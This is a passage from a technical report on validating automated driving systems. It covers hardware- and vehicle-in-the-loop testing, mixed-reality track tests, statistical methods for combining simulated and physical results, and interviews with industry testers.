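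Liu and colleagues also drove a Lincoln MKZ with Autoware around the track among simulated vehicles. They observed a variety of crashes, consistent with the simulated laps, but did not report a crash rate for the physical car. The car again received the true positions of other road users, and the traffic came from the same simulation, so the laps mainly tested whether Autoware's decisions had similar results when a physical car carried them out.

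## Full-size vehicles and control computers connected to a simulator

In a track test every component is physical, so a failure doesn't show which one caused it. Engineers can instead start from a simulation and make one part physical at a time, beginning with the control computer and ending with the whole car. In two experiments with full-size cars, physical brakes and steering led to near-collisions or erratic driving that software-in-the-loop (SiL) tests had not shown. There is less published evidence about the control computer.

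### How a hardware-in-the-loop bench works

A carmaker's hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) bench tests the control computer that will go into the car, with its final software. *Model-based Fault Classification for Automotive Software* (2022) notes that test engineers receive this unit as a black box, so they can only send it signals and record its responses. One cycle on the bench works like this:

1. The simulator calculates where the car and the other road users are, and produces the data that the car's sensors would record.
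2. The bench sends these data to the computer, along with the messages that the rest of the car would normally supply, such as wheel speeds. Without those messages, the software may report a fault and refuse to drive.
3. The computer processes the data and sends out steering, throttle and braking commands.
4. The bench records each command and its time of arrival, then passes it to a simulated vehicle.
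5. The simulated vehicle moves, and the next cycle begins.

A real-time clock keeps the cycle on schedule. If a camera takes ten images a second, the bench must deliver one every 100 milliseconds, even if the computer is still processing the previous one. The simulator must also produce each image on time, because a late image has the same effect on the computer as a faulty camera.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a research bench in which CARLA runs on a workstation and sends images over an Ethernet cable to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer designed for robots and vehicles. The Jetson runs the driving software, processes three or six camera streams at 10 images a second, and returns commands 100 times a second. This bench can reveal problems caused by limited computing hardware, but not problems with a carmaker's own control unit or wiring.

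### Why SiL can hide a delay

Many SiL tests stop the simulated world while the driving software calculates its next command. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) calls this the conventional synchronous mode. In this mode, software that needs half a second to recognize a pedestrian drives as well as software that needs a hundredth of a second, because the pedestrian stands still in the meantime. CARLA can also run without waiting, but the delay then depends on the workstation, not the car's computer.

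Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) stops 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian in SiL. On the physical car, braking starts 100 milliseconds later, and in that time the car covers

20 × 0.1 = 2.0 metres.

This is 0.5 metres more than the margin, so the car hits the pedestrian. If it brakes at 8 m/s², its speed on impact is √(2 × 8 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8 metres per second, or about 10 km/h.

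The margin of 1.5 metres allows a delay of only 75 milliseconds. Whether a HiL bench reveals the failure depends on where the delay arises. If the computer causes 40 milliseconds of it and the brakes cause 60, the results are:

| Setup | Delay included | Extra distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiL | none | 0 m | stops 1.5 m short |
| HiL (control computer attached) | 40 ms | 0.8 m | stops 0.7 m short |
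| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | 100 ms | 2.0 m | hits the pedestrian |

The HiL test also gives false confidence here. Recording the stopping distance, rather than only "pass", would at least let a team notice that the margin has more than halved.

A delay can do more harm than the extra distance travelled during it suggests, because the software keeps steering and braking on outdated information. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that added delays to driving networks in simulation. The car completed at least 91% of its routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it completed at most about 8% and crashed on at least 83%. Performance dropped sharply at around 150 milliseconds.

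That experiment needed no physical computer, so SiL can reproduce the effect of a delay once someone has measured it. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization* proposes doing this by having the simulated car keep its previous steering and braking commands until the new ones would be ready. Engineers still need a bench to measure how long the real computer takes, especially when it is hot or busy with other tasks.

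### Timing faults that researchers inserted

To show that HiL finds faults that SiL misses, researchers would have to run the same software through the same scenarios in both, without planting faults, and compare what went wrong. Published comparisons of this kind are scarce. The *FaultGene* experiments address the narrower question of how badly a timing or computing fault affects the driving if it occurs.

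Yuan and Kurdahi deliberately delayed or dropped camera images, shifted the cameras' assumed positions, and flipped bits in the processors. The table gives the share of drives that a modular driving system completed successfully as it lost more images. The percentages are consistent with about 240 drives per entry.

| Images lost | Sharp turn | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
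| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

Lost images affect overtaking much more than vehicle following, probably because an overtaking car has to track several changing distances at once. A team that tested only vehicle following might therefore conclude that lost images hardly matter.

The researchers chose these loss rates, so the results don't show how often the Jetson would lose images by itself. They also didn't run a SiL comparison, and a SiL test could drop the same images. The evidence therefore supports testing for timing faults more strongly than it supports using physical hardware to do so.

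Including faults also makes the coverage problem larger. If a team tests each cell of the 360-cell grid at four rates of image loss, it has 1,440 cells to fill. *FaultGene* addresses this with a language model that rewrites ordinary scenarios to include a fault. For the modular system, 96% of its test programs compiled and 93% of those ran, so about 89% were usable, compared with 55% for a language model without the extra training. The researchers estimate that it cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. But in the hardest case, overtaking at 10% image loss, the generated tests were somewhat too easy, with a success rate of 62.3% instead of 54.6%.

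### A physical car that brakes for simulated obstacles

Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing adds the real brakes, steering and the rest of the car to the test setup. *From Code to Road* (2026) notes that a laboratory test bench needs less space than a road and makes tests easier to repeat. However, the tyres turn on rollers, so the bench does not test their grip on a road. The paper also presents a new ViL framework for cars in which one central computer runs the driving software. The most informative comparisons between ViL and software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing date from 2022 and 2024.

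In *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop*, Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues (2022) drove an electric Smart on an empty track in Germany while a simple automated driving function reacted to obstacles in CARLA. The function ran on a computer outside the car and sent its commands over Wi-Fi to motors that pressed the pedals and turned the steering wheel. In SiL, the same function drove a fairly detailed vehicle model. Both setups gave the function the exact positions of other road users, so perception can't explain the differences between their results.

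Over 12 runs, the average time from the brake command to the first deceleration was 16 milliseconds in SiL and 225 milliseconds with the physical car. The Wi-Fi link accounted for only about 5 milliseconds. At 40 km/h, the 209-millisecond difference adds 2.3 metres to the stopping distance. Some of the delay probably came from the motors on the pedals, and a car with electronically controlled brakes might respond faster.

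The physical car also behaved in ways that SiL had not shown:

- **Interrupted braking.** The car braked harder than the function had requested, which increased the estimated time to collision. The function then judged the situation safe and released the brakes, so the car sped up slightly before braking again.
- **False targets.** In a test with a child hidden behind parked cars, the Smart drifted sideways until the function treated the parked cars as obstacles. At 40 and 50 km/h, it often braked before the child appeared.
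- **Poor control at low speed.** The car could not hold a speed below about 5 km/h, so it repeatedly sped up and slowed down behind a walking pedestrian.
- **Less consistent stops.** The band containing 95% of the stopping positions was 64 centimetres wide, compared with 4 centimetres in SiL.

The wider spread can change whether a test passes. If a car must stop at least 0.5 metres short of an obstacle and usually stops 0.7 metres short, it will always pass with a spread of 4 centimetres but sometimes fail with a spread of 64 centimetres.

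Drechsler and colleagues also compared the two setups in four emergency-braking scenarios at four speeds. The difference in vehicle motion grew with speed. They reported average differences between the curves, but did not report how many verdicts changed or repeat the tests with physical obstacles. Some of the faults may therefore come from the pedal motors or from a controller tuned for the simulated car, and might not appear in a production vehicle.

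Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, used a Toyota RAV4 on rollers that allowed it to steer. The driving software, an open-source driver-assistance system called Openpilot, received CARLA's camera images in both ViL and SiL. In one test, the car approached a stationary vehicle at 30 mph, with five runs for each of nine combinations of weather, lighting and vehicle ahead.

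Many of the 45 ViL runs ended in a collision or near-collision with the simulated vehicle, while the SiL runs showed little sign of danger. Openpilot's perception contributed to the problem, since the more it overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, the closer the car came to a collision (a correlation of −0.89). In SiL, the simulated car responded more sharply to commands, which may have compensated for late braking. The Toyota's brakes therefore explain only part of the result, and a physical part can expose a weakness elsewhere in the system.

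These collisions don't establish that a Toyota with Openpilot would crash on a road. The researchers had turned off the radar, and the distance errors came from simulated images. Part of the SiL car's geometry came from a Tesla, so a better vehicle model might have revealed the danger without hardware.

The experiment also suggests how to extend a few ViL runs to more conditions. Beck and colleagues moved the simulated car along a recorded path and ran only the perception software. The software's average distance errors predicted how close the Toyota had come to a collision in the same nine conditions. They then tested 333 sun positions without the Toyota and found that a sun behind and to the right was dangerous, apparently because roadside pillars cast shadows. This method predicts results on the rollers, which may differ from those on a road.

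### How AD-VILS measures reliability

Researchers can check a ViL platform by driving the same routes in physical surroundings. *A Reliability Evaluation Methodology for X-in-the-Loop Simulation in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Oh, Cho and Yoo, 2024) describes a method for this that builds on the AD-VILS platform. Testers run each scenario several times in ViL and several times physically, then compare signals such as speed, steering and distance to the vehicle ahead.

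For each pair of runs, the method calculates a similarity score, which is the average of three numbers:

- the correlation between the two curves;
- 1 minus the point-by-point error;
- 1 minus an error that combines differences in size and timing.

It then compares ViL with the physical runs' own consistency:

correlation index = (similarity of ViL runs to physical runs / similarity of physical runs to each other) × 100%

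If physical runs have an average similarity of 0.90 to each other and ViL runs have an average similarity of 0.81 to the physical runs, the index is 0.81/0.90, or 90%. Dividing by the similarity between physical runs is fair to ViL, because no simulation should have to match a physical car more closely than the car matches itself. A second index shows whether ViL runs are at least about as repeatable as physical ones.

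A team at Kookmin University in Seoul applied the method in *XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* (2025). They drove a Hyundai Kona through six scenarios at three speeds, with five runs in each setup. In the earlier study, sideways acceleration had scored 71.8%, below the pass mark of 76.3%. It now scored about 88%, mainly because the simulator triggered lane changes automatically instead of relying on a tester. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to the tester's timing rather than inaccuracy in the simulation.

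All six scenarios passed, but agreement was worse at higher speeds. The index for a simple lane change fell from 95.8% at 30 km/h to 92.5% at 70 km/h. When the car changed lanes behind another vehicle, the index fell from 89.5% at 60 km/h to 82.8% at 100 km/h.

The index understates this decline because, in the simple lane change, the physical runs also became less similar to each other, falling from 0.922 to 0.873. Multiplying these values by the index gives the similarity between ViL and physical runs, which fell from about 0.88 to 0.81. Less consistent physical runs also lower the pass mark, so careless track testing can make a ViL platform easier to approve.

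The Kookmin team nevertheless concluded that testers could check a scenario at one representative speed. They based this on how similar the patterns of scores were at the three speeds, but they derived the threshold for similarity from the same data. The threshold equals the lowest of the six scenarios' best similarity values, minus the average spread within a scenario. If every similarity value had been 10%, the threshold would also have been 10%, and every scenario would have passed. Passing this threshold is therefore a poor reason to skip the high-speed tests, where the agreement was weakest.

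The comparison also covered only routine driving, such as changing lanes and following a car, and did not include verdicts. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) cautions that whether such results transfer to physical vehicles still depends on the platform and the scenario. It also recommends storing each result with the vehicle's condition and software version, since new tyres or a software update could invalidate an old comparison.

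### Virtual road users around a real car

*Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) tested a small electric road vehicle in mixed reality (MR), drawing virtual pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles into its camera images as it drove on a closed track. The software placed each object by satellite positioning, matched the sunlight to the time and weather, and added shadows.

They tested a modular system and an end-to-end network in 40 variations of four dangerous scenarios. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a virtual collision.

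| Scenario | Modular system | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Vehicle running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian crossing unexpectedly | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrian hidden until the last moment | 96% | 58% |

A human driver watching the altered images on a screen collided in 8% of runs in the hidden-pedestrian scenario, so the scenario was difficult but collisions were usually avoidable.

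The end-to-end network often braked too late for pedestrians, which had rarely happened when the researchers tested it on recorded data. Shen and colleagues suggest that the delay on the car differed from the delay in training. This is plausibly a timing fault that appears only on the vehicle, but the evidence is incomplete because the tests on recorded data were not a SiL comparison and drawing the virtual objects added its own delay.

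The researchers also placed physical obstacles on the track and repeated the runs with virtual copies. The modular system stopped without a collision in both versions, but its final positions differed by 1.09 metres on average, a large difference for a target speed of only 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h). The verdicts all agreed because the car had enough clearance, so the experiment provides little evidence about tests close to the pass/fail limit.

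Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used augmented reality for much larger traffic tests in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They drove a physical automated car among simulated vehicles on a highway track and an urban track. They had trained the simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and they weighted the results to match ordinary traffic, as Liu and colleagues later did at Mcity. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic, which makes it practical to test rare conflicts with a physical car. However, the tests don't show whether the car would react the same way to physical vehicles.

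### Errors that the combination adds

Connecting a car to a simulator creates new sources of error, which can cause false alarms or false confidence.

Tracking errors put virtual objects in the wrong place. The positioning system on the Smart was accurate to about 2 centimetres, which is good enough for most tests. An error in the car's measured direction can shift objects much further. If the direction is wrong by half a degree, a virtual pedestrian 40 metres ahead appears about 35 centimetres to one side (40 × tan 0.5°). A pedestrian at the edge of the lane could then appear to be outside it.

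Rendering virtual objects adds a delay that a physical scene would not. In Sim-on-Wheels, it lengthened the modular system's time from camera image to command by 98 milliseconds, from 357 to 455, or about 27%. In that extra time, a car moving at 2 metres per second travels about 0.2 metres, but at 20 metres per second it travels about 2 metres, which could make a safe car fail the test.

The sensors may also contradict each other. Sim-on-Wheels changed the camera images and their depth data, but a virtual pedestrian reflects no radar waves. An automated driving system that combines cameras with radar might treat the pedestrian as a camera error. Beck and colleagues avoided this conflict by turning off the radar, but then could not test whether radar would have prevented the collisions.

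Virtual objects also exert no force on the car. A virtual lorry creates no gust of wind as it passes, and a car that hits a virtual kerb drives through it. Any driving recorded after such a contact is meaningless. Simulated weather has the same limitation. In the Toyota experiment, the heaviest rain setting changed Openpilot's input but not how the car moved.

### Which faults each physical part can reveal

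| Physical part | Faults it can reveal | Faults that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Control computer | missed deadlines, overload, lost or badly formatted messages | slow brakes, dirty sensors, poor grip |
| Sensor | glare, noise, missing lidar points, wrong mounting angle | whether the car can still stop after a late detection |
| Brakes and steering | slow response, braking too hard, poor control at low speed | skidding, if the wheels turn on rollers |
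| Tyres and road surface | longer stopping distances, sliding, drift on a sloping road | camera and lidar faults, if their data are simulated |
| Whole vehicle | combined faults, such as a distance error followed by slow braking | reactions of real drivers and pedestrians |

A team that suspects the vehicle's computer is overloaded can start with a HiL bench, which is cheaper than a car and a track. Testing for problems on wet roads requires physical tyres on a wet surface, however good the bench is.

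The same distinction applies to coverage. If a car drives on a dry track while its camera software receives images of rain, the run can count towards the 90 rain cells for perception, but not for braking. A team could record the physical parts used in each cell and report separate coverage figures for the computer, the sensors and the brakes.

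## Combining simulated and physical results in one estimate

A team that has run 100 physical tests and 10,000 simulated ones can combine the results into one estimate of physical performance. The physical tests reveal the simulator's errors, and the many simulations make the estimate more precise. Sim2Val, a method from NVIDIA, does this for averages, such as the mean distance to the nearest vehicle. In one set of road data, it made 138 physical tests as informative as 807. It helps much less with rare failures, and it can give badly wrong estimates if the team chose its physical tests for coverage or because it expected the car to fail.

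### How Sim2Val corrects a physical average

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with n paired tests, each of which has a physical and a simulated result for the same scenario. They add N further scenarios that run only in simulation. Suppose a team measures how close the car comes to another vehicle and gets these averages:

- 4.0 metres in 100 physical tests;
- 4.7 metres in the simulated versions of the same 100 tests;
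- 5.2 metres in 10,000 further simulations.

In simulation, the car came 0.5 metres closer in the paired scenarios than in the others. The 100 scenarios were therefore probably tighter than usual, and the physical average of 4.0 metres is probably too low. Sim2Val corrects it by a multiple, b, of that difference:

estimate = physical mean − b × (simulated mean on the paired tests − simulated mean on the extra tests)

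With b = 0.9, the estimate is 4.0 − 0.9 × (4.7 − 5.2) = 4.45 metres. The simulator overestimated the distance by 0.7 metres on the paired tests, but a constant error like this cancels because it affects both simulated means equally.

If the paired and extra scenarios come from the same population, the two simulated means are equal on average, so the correction adds no bias for any fixed b. The choice of b affects only the precision. Let F be the physical result of a test and G the simulated one. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would change if the team started again with new scenarios, is

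Var(F)/n − 2b Cov(F, G)/n + b² Var(G) × (1/n + 1/N)

where Cov(F, G), the covariance, is positive if the two results tend to rise and fall together. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best value:

b = N/(N + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

Substituting this into the variance gives

variance = Var(F)/n × (1 − r²N/(N + n))

where r is the correlation between F and G. The physical tests alone would give a variance of Var(F)/n, so the combined data are worth n / (1 − r²N/(N + n)) physical tests. For 100 pairs and 10,000 extra simulations, N/(N + n) is 0.990. A correlation of 0.8 then gives 100 / (1 − 0.64 × 0.990) ≈ 273 tests, while a correlation of 0.3 gives only about 110.

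| Correlation | 100 extra simulations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 149 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 239 | 273 |
| 0.95 | 182 | 557 | 940 |

When the correlation between simulated and physical results is 0.3, going from 100 simulations to 10,000 helps only as much as adding five physical tests. A team in that position would gain more from improving its simulator than from running more simulations.

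Statisticians call G a control variate, and the technique is much older than Sim2Val. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) used it to estimate crash rates, but entirely within simulation.

### Savings in the published experiments

In the road experiment, an end-to-end driving system drove a physical car, and the researchers picked out events at intersections and on bends. For each event, a simulator replayed 2 seconds of the recording, then let the same system drive through a reconstruction of the scene for 8 seconds.

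| Event and measurement | Pairs | Extra simulations | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Bends, distance to nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Intersections, distance from lane centre | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Bends, distance from lane centre | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

The comparison with 807 physical tests comes from the first row, and the 83% that NVIDIA reports for its AlpaSim simulator probably does too. With so few extra simulations, even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance by only about 85%. The last row is less certain, because the paper's variances imply a reduction of 92%, which is more than the formula allows.

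These savings depend on correlations above 0.9, which are plausible for short simulations that start from a recording. Correlations may be lower when the car leaves the recorded route. Both measurements are distances, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method estimates failure rates. The true average was also unknown, so the narrower intervals couldn't be checked against it.

When the correlation is low, Sim2Val can train a small neural network to predict the physical result from the simulated result and features of the scenario. The network's prediction then replaces G. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and physical errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and the basic method reduced the variance by less than 1%. Training the network on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could not also be used in the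 estimate, so the variance was only about 6% lower than with all 200 physical runs. Luo and colleagues equate the improvement to 38% more physical tests, which seems to ignore the pairs used for training. If those pairs are counted, the improvement is equivalent to about 13 extra runs.

In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) removed the need for paired results. They train a network on data from other regions, simulators or software versions, then correct its predictions with a smaller number of tests of the current system. In one experiment, using American data to help estimate a driving system's planning error in Germany reduced the estimate's variance by 15–20%. In another, using results from five earlier versions of a system to help evaluate the sixth reduced the variance by 38.4%. Neither experiment included physical drives by the system under test. The second used closed-loop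 simulation as a stand-in for reality, so it supports the statistical method but not the simulator's accuracy.

### Why rare failures are harder

The same formula works for failure rates if each failure counts as 1 and each pass as 0, but the correlation then depends on how common failures are as well as on the simulator.

In the 2020 track study by Fremont and colleagues, the simulated and physical verdicts had a correlation of about 0.61, but the team had chosen many tests that looked dangerous. If only 5% of simulated tests failed and, as in the study, 62.5% of those failures and 6.7% of the passes were unsafe on the track, the correlation would be 0.42. Running 100 tests both in simulation and on the track, plus 10,000 extra simulations, would then give an estimate about as precise as one from 121 physical tests.

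Even with an excellent simulator, estimating the rate of deaths on public roads would take an impractical amount of driving. A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and physical results, with unlimited simulation, would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to about 1.7 billion.

The method also needs some failures among the pairs. If a car fails one test in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 physical tests will include no failures. Every F is then zero, so the calculated covariance and b are zero too. Sim2Val would estimate a failure rate of zero with a variance of zero, although 100 passes rule out only rates above about 3%. Fixing b at 1 doesn't solve this, because if the paired simulations also contain no failures, the estimate is the simulator's failure rate without any correction.

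Zhao and colleagues suggest a Bayesian comparison that doesn't require paired road and simulated runs. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. With no prior assumptions about either rate, the probability that the road rate is higher than the simulated one is about 93%. This comparison checks whether the simulator is too lenient overall, but it can't use individual simulations to make the road estimate more precise.

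### What goes wrong with few pairs

The best b depends on the correlation, which the team usually has to estimate from the same small set of pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a poor estimate of b can make the combined result less precise than physical tests alone. For normally distributed data and unlimited simulation, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.32 for 12. The paper also found that using the same pairs to choose b and to calculate the uncertainty tends to make the intervals too narrow. Using separate pairs for each calculation avoids this but raises the threshold.

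*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests SureSim, a method that fixes b at 1 instead of estimating it, on a robot arm. SureSim's intervals remain valid for small samples. With 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.72, it saved about 25% of the physical trials, roughly half of what the Sim2Val formula would predict. With a correlation near zero, it saved none. In a separate test where one simulator stood in for reality, Sim2Val's intervals appeared to miss the true average more often as the number of simulations grew, so a narrow Sim2Val interval may overstate the estimate's precision.

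The pairs must also come from the current version of the vehicle. If the software changes after the physical tests, the physical mean applies to the old version, and running more simulations will not correct it.

### Physical tests chosen for coverage or expected failure

Sim2Val assumes that the paired and extra scenarios come from the same population, and that this population matches the driving the team wants to describe. Tests chosen for coverage usually violate this assumption.

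Suppose 90% of trips are dry and 10% wet, with these failure rates:

| | Physical | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1% | 1% |
| Wet | 20% | 5% |
| All trips | 2.9% | 1.4% |

To cover both conditions, the team runs half its physical tests in wet conditions. On average, 10.5% of all these tests fail physically and 3% fail in simulation. With b = 1, the estimate is 10.5 − (3 − 1.4) = 8.9%, three times the true rate, because the correction removes only the part of the extra danger that the simulator reproduces.

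Choosing only simulated failures for physical testing gives a worse estimate. In the example based on the track study, 5% of simulated tests fail, and 62.5% of those also fail physically. The estimated failure rate is then 62.5 − (100 − 5) = −32.5%, which is impossible. The true rate is 9.5%.

Weighting can correct the bias, as in importance sampling, if the team selects tests at random with known probabilities above zero. Testers using the method from *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) start with the simulated result for every scenario. For each scenario they also test physically, they subtract the simulated result from the physical one, divide the difference by the probability of selecting that scenario, and add this correction to the simulated result. They then average the values for all scenarios, corrected or not.

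If 50 of 1,000 simulations fail, for example, a team might select each failure with a probability of 40% and each pass with a probability of 2.1%, for about 20 track tests of each kind. A false alarm then counts 2.5 times and a case of false confidence 47.5 times. These weights give the correct failure rate of 9.5% on average. But a single case of false confidence raises the estimate by almost 5 percentage points, and there is a 25% chance that track tests of 20 simulated passes will find none. Zrnic and Candès recommend testing most often where the predictions are likely to be most wrong. For a simulator that doesn't model spray, this would include scenarios on wet motorways.

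The extra simulations need suitable weights too, since one run in each cell of the 360-cell grid counts snow as heavily as dry weather.

### A range for one physical outcome

Sim2Val estimates an average, whereas conformal prediction gives a range for the outcome of a single test. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe that a team could apply to paired braking tests:

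1. For each of 99 pairs, calculate how far apart the simulated and physical stopping positions are.
2. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.6 metres.
3. For a new simulated test, add and subtract 0.6 metres to get a 90% range for the physical result.

If the car must stop at least 0.5 metres short of a pedestrian and stops 1.5 metres short in simulation, the range is 0.9 to 2.1 metres, all of which would pass. If it stops 0.8 metres short in simulation, the range is 0.2 to 1.4 metres, which includes both passes and failures, so the team has a good reason to run a physical test.

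The method works because the error in a new test from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however inaccurate the simulator is, though a worse simulator produces wider ranges. A 90% range requires at least 9 pairs, a 95% range 19 and a 99% range 99, so twelve track tests are enough only for a 90% range.

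The 90% is an average over all tests, and the rate in a particular condition can be very different. If the ranges contained the physical result every time in dry weather, fog and snow but only 60% of the time in rain, the average across the 360-cell grid would still be 90%. A team could calculate separate ranges for each kind of weather, but doing this for every cell would take at least 9 × 360 = 3,240 physical tests. The method also doesn't limit how bad the remaining 10% of outcomes can be. Because the 99 pairs are a sample, the true figure for one set of pairs could easily be 85% or 95%.

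Conformal prediction has the same problem as Sim2Val when the pairs come from different conditions than the new tests. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights the pairs to correct for known differences in how often each condition occurs. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) instead widens the range to allow for a difference of limited size. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the two settings, a 90% range has to be about as wide as a 95% range would otherwise be. If the difference could be 10 points, the method can't guarantee a finite 90% range. The user has to assume the limit, and the researchers tested the method only in simulation.

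There is little published evidence from physical vehicles. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) uses conformal prediction to give a range for how far a car may stray sideways from its planned path. The method rejects a manoeuvre if that range extends beyond the permitted limit. "Coverage" in the title means the share of outcomes that fall inside the range, not the share of situations tested. The data came from simulation, so the results don't show that the ranges would hold on a road. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking such ranges against independent physical measurements.

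*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains why calibrating error ranges on simulated data alone is dangerous. Software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation makes larger errors on real images than on synthetic ones, so ranges based on synthetic images are too narrow. They still look plausible, and users can't tell from the output that they are wrong. Engineers can't obtain reliably labeled real images in orbit, but a carmaker can measure its system's errors on a test track.

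## What companies do and what assessors require

Companies that test self-driving vehicles rarely publish the paired simulated and physical results that these methods need. Interviews with nine practitioners suggest that teams choose a test setup by which faults it can reveal and have no settled rule for when to stop testing. New United Nations rules will require manufacturers to set coverage targets and document their simulators' errors, but the rules leave the figures to the manufacturers. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has published numerical tolerances for simulation, though only for driver assistance.

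### How nine practitioners assign tests

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with nine people who develop or test ADSs at nine companies. They were based in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium, but not in the United States, where Waymo runs its robotaxis. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees. The researchers recruited seven interviewees through their own contacts and two by approaching companies, and they did not inspect any test records. The study is therefore useful evidence of how some engineers reason, but it can't show how common a practice is.

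Eight of the nine described a range of in-the-loop tests, from pure software to a whole vehicle. They started from the function and its requirements, then asked which setup could provide the evidence, rather than following a fixed sequence.

| Setup | Why the practitioners use it |
|---|---|
| Simulation | runs many scenarios cheaply, including rare and dangerous ones, and makes faults easier to isolate |
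| HiL and ViL | can reveal hardware failures, delays and other physical effects |
| Track | adds real sensors and a real vehicle under controlled conditions |
| Public road | exposes the vehicle to situations that the simulation may not contain |

Parking and motorway driving therefore need different test plans. Teams also return to simulation after a road test because the software or the list of scenarios has changed.

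The cost of a physical test includes more than track time. A tester at a service company explained that engineers may first have to fit a car with cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read its internal signals. If the car then fails a certification test, the team may have to book another test.

### How they decide that testing is enough

No interviewee described a single threshold for release. One judged results against requirements the team had set before testing, and two used measures of performance and coverage. Two relied partly on experience where the limit was unclear, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested.

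Two practitioners also described a form of saturation, in which release depends on whether the car keeps behaving as expected as its mileage grows. One company releases its software in stages, each with a mileage target. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from common faults, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. By the zero-failure formula, 100,000 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 33,000 miles.

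Another interviewee treated certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard. A system analyst with nine years in the field arranged the evidence into a structured safety argument, which links each claim about the car to the tests that support it. But the analyst still found it hard to define "safe enough" for the argument's top-level claim. The practitioners could add scenarios to their collections but had no established method for telling when coverage was sufficient.

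### Where they distrust simulation

The practitioners' doubts about simulation mostly concerned perception. They mentioned materials, reflections, shadows and lighting, which can make a simulated scene differ from a real one. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may therefore be unsuitable for testing a camera system. Some saw promise in Gaussian splatting but noted that it still has trouble with reflections and objects that change shape.

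They also distrusted some of the scenarios. One engineering manager warned that programs that search for dangerous situations can produce ones that are unrealistic or unrepresentative of real driving. A failure in such a test may reveal a weakness in the software but provide little evidence about safety on the road.

A senior engineer in the United Kingdom raised a problem that even a perfect simulator would not solve. Developers often build a neural network on powerful computers, then compress it to run on the car. One method, quantization, stores the network's numbers with less precision. Suppose the software brakes for a pedestrian only if the network's confidence is at least 0.50. The original network gives 0.52 and the compressed one 0.48, so the car brakes in a SiL test of the original but not on the road. Practitioners address this by repeating the simulated tests after compression.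 A HiL bench would also reveal any change in timing.

A tester in China described critical failures in physical testing that happen only occasionally and that the team can't reproduce under identical conditions. Such failures are hard to pair with a simulated test because nobody knows which conditions to copy.

Song and colleagues do not report how often any company's simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. Another interviewee complained that developers rarely share comparable results or even their sensor configurations. The practitioners' distrust of simulated perception fits the published experiments, but the interviews do not measure the problem.

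### Waymo's simulated and physical miles

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That is below RAND's threshold of 275 million miles without a death but far above its threshold of 4 million for injuries. Over those miles, Waymo replaced many specialized software modules with fewer, larger models, so the total covers more than one version of the software.

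Waymo uses simulation to practise events that are hard to arrange on a road, such as a car cutting across three motorway lanes. It considers replayed recordings insufficient and also runs closed-loop simulations, in which other vehicles react to the self-driving car. It builds some of these with its generative world model. The company also stages physical hazards on closed courses.

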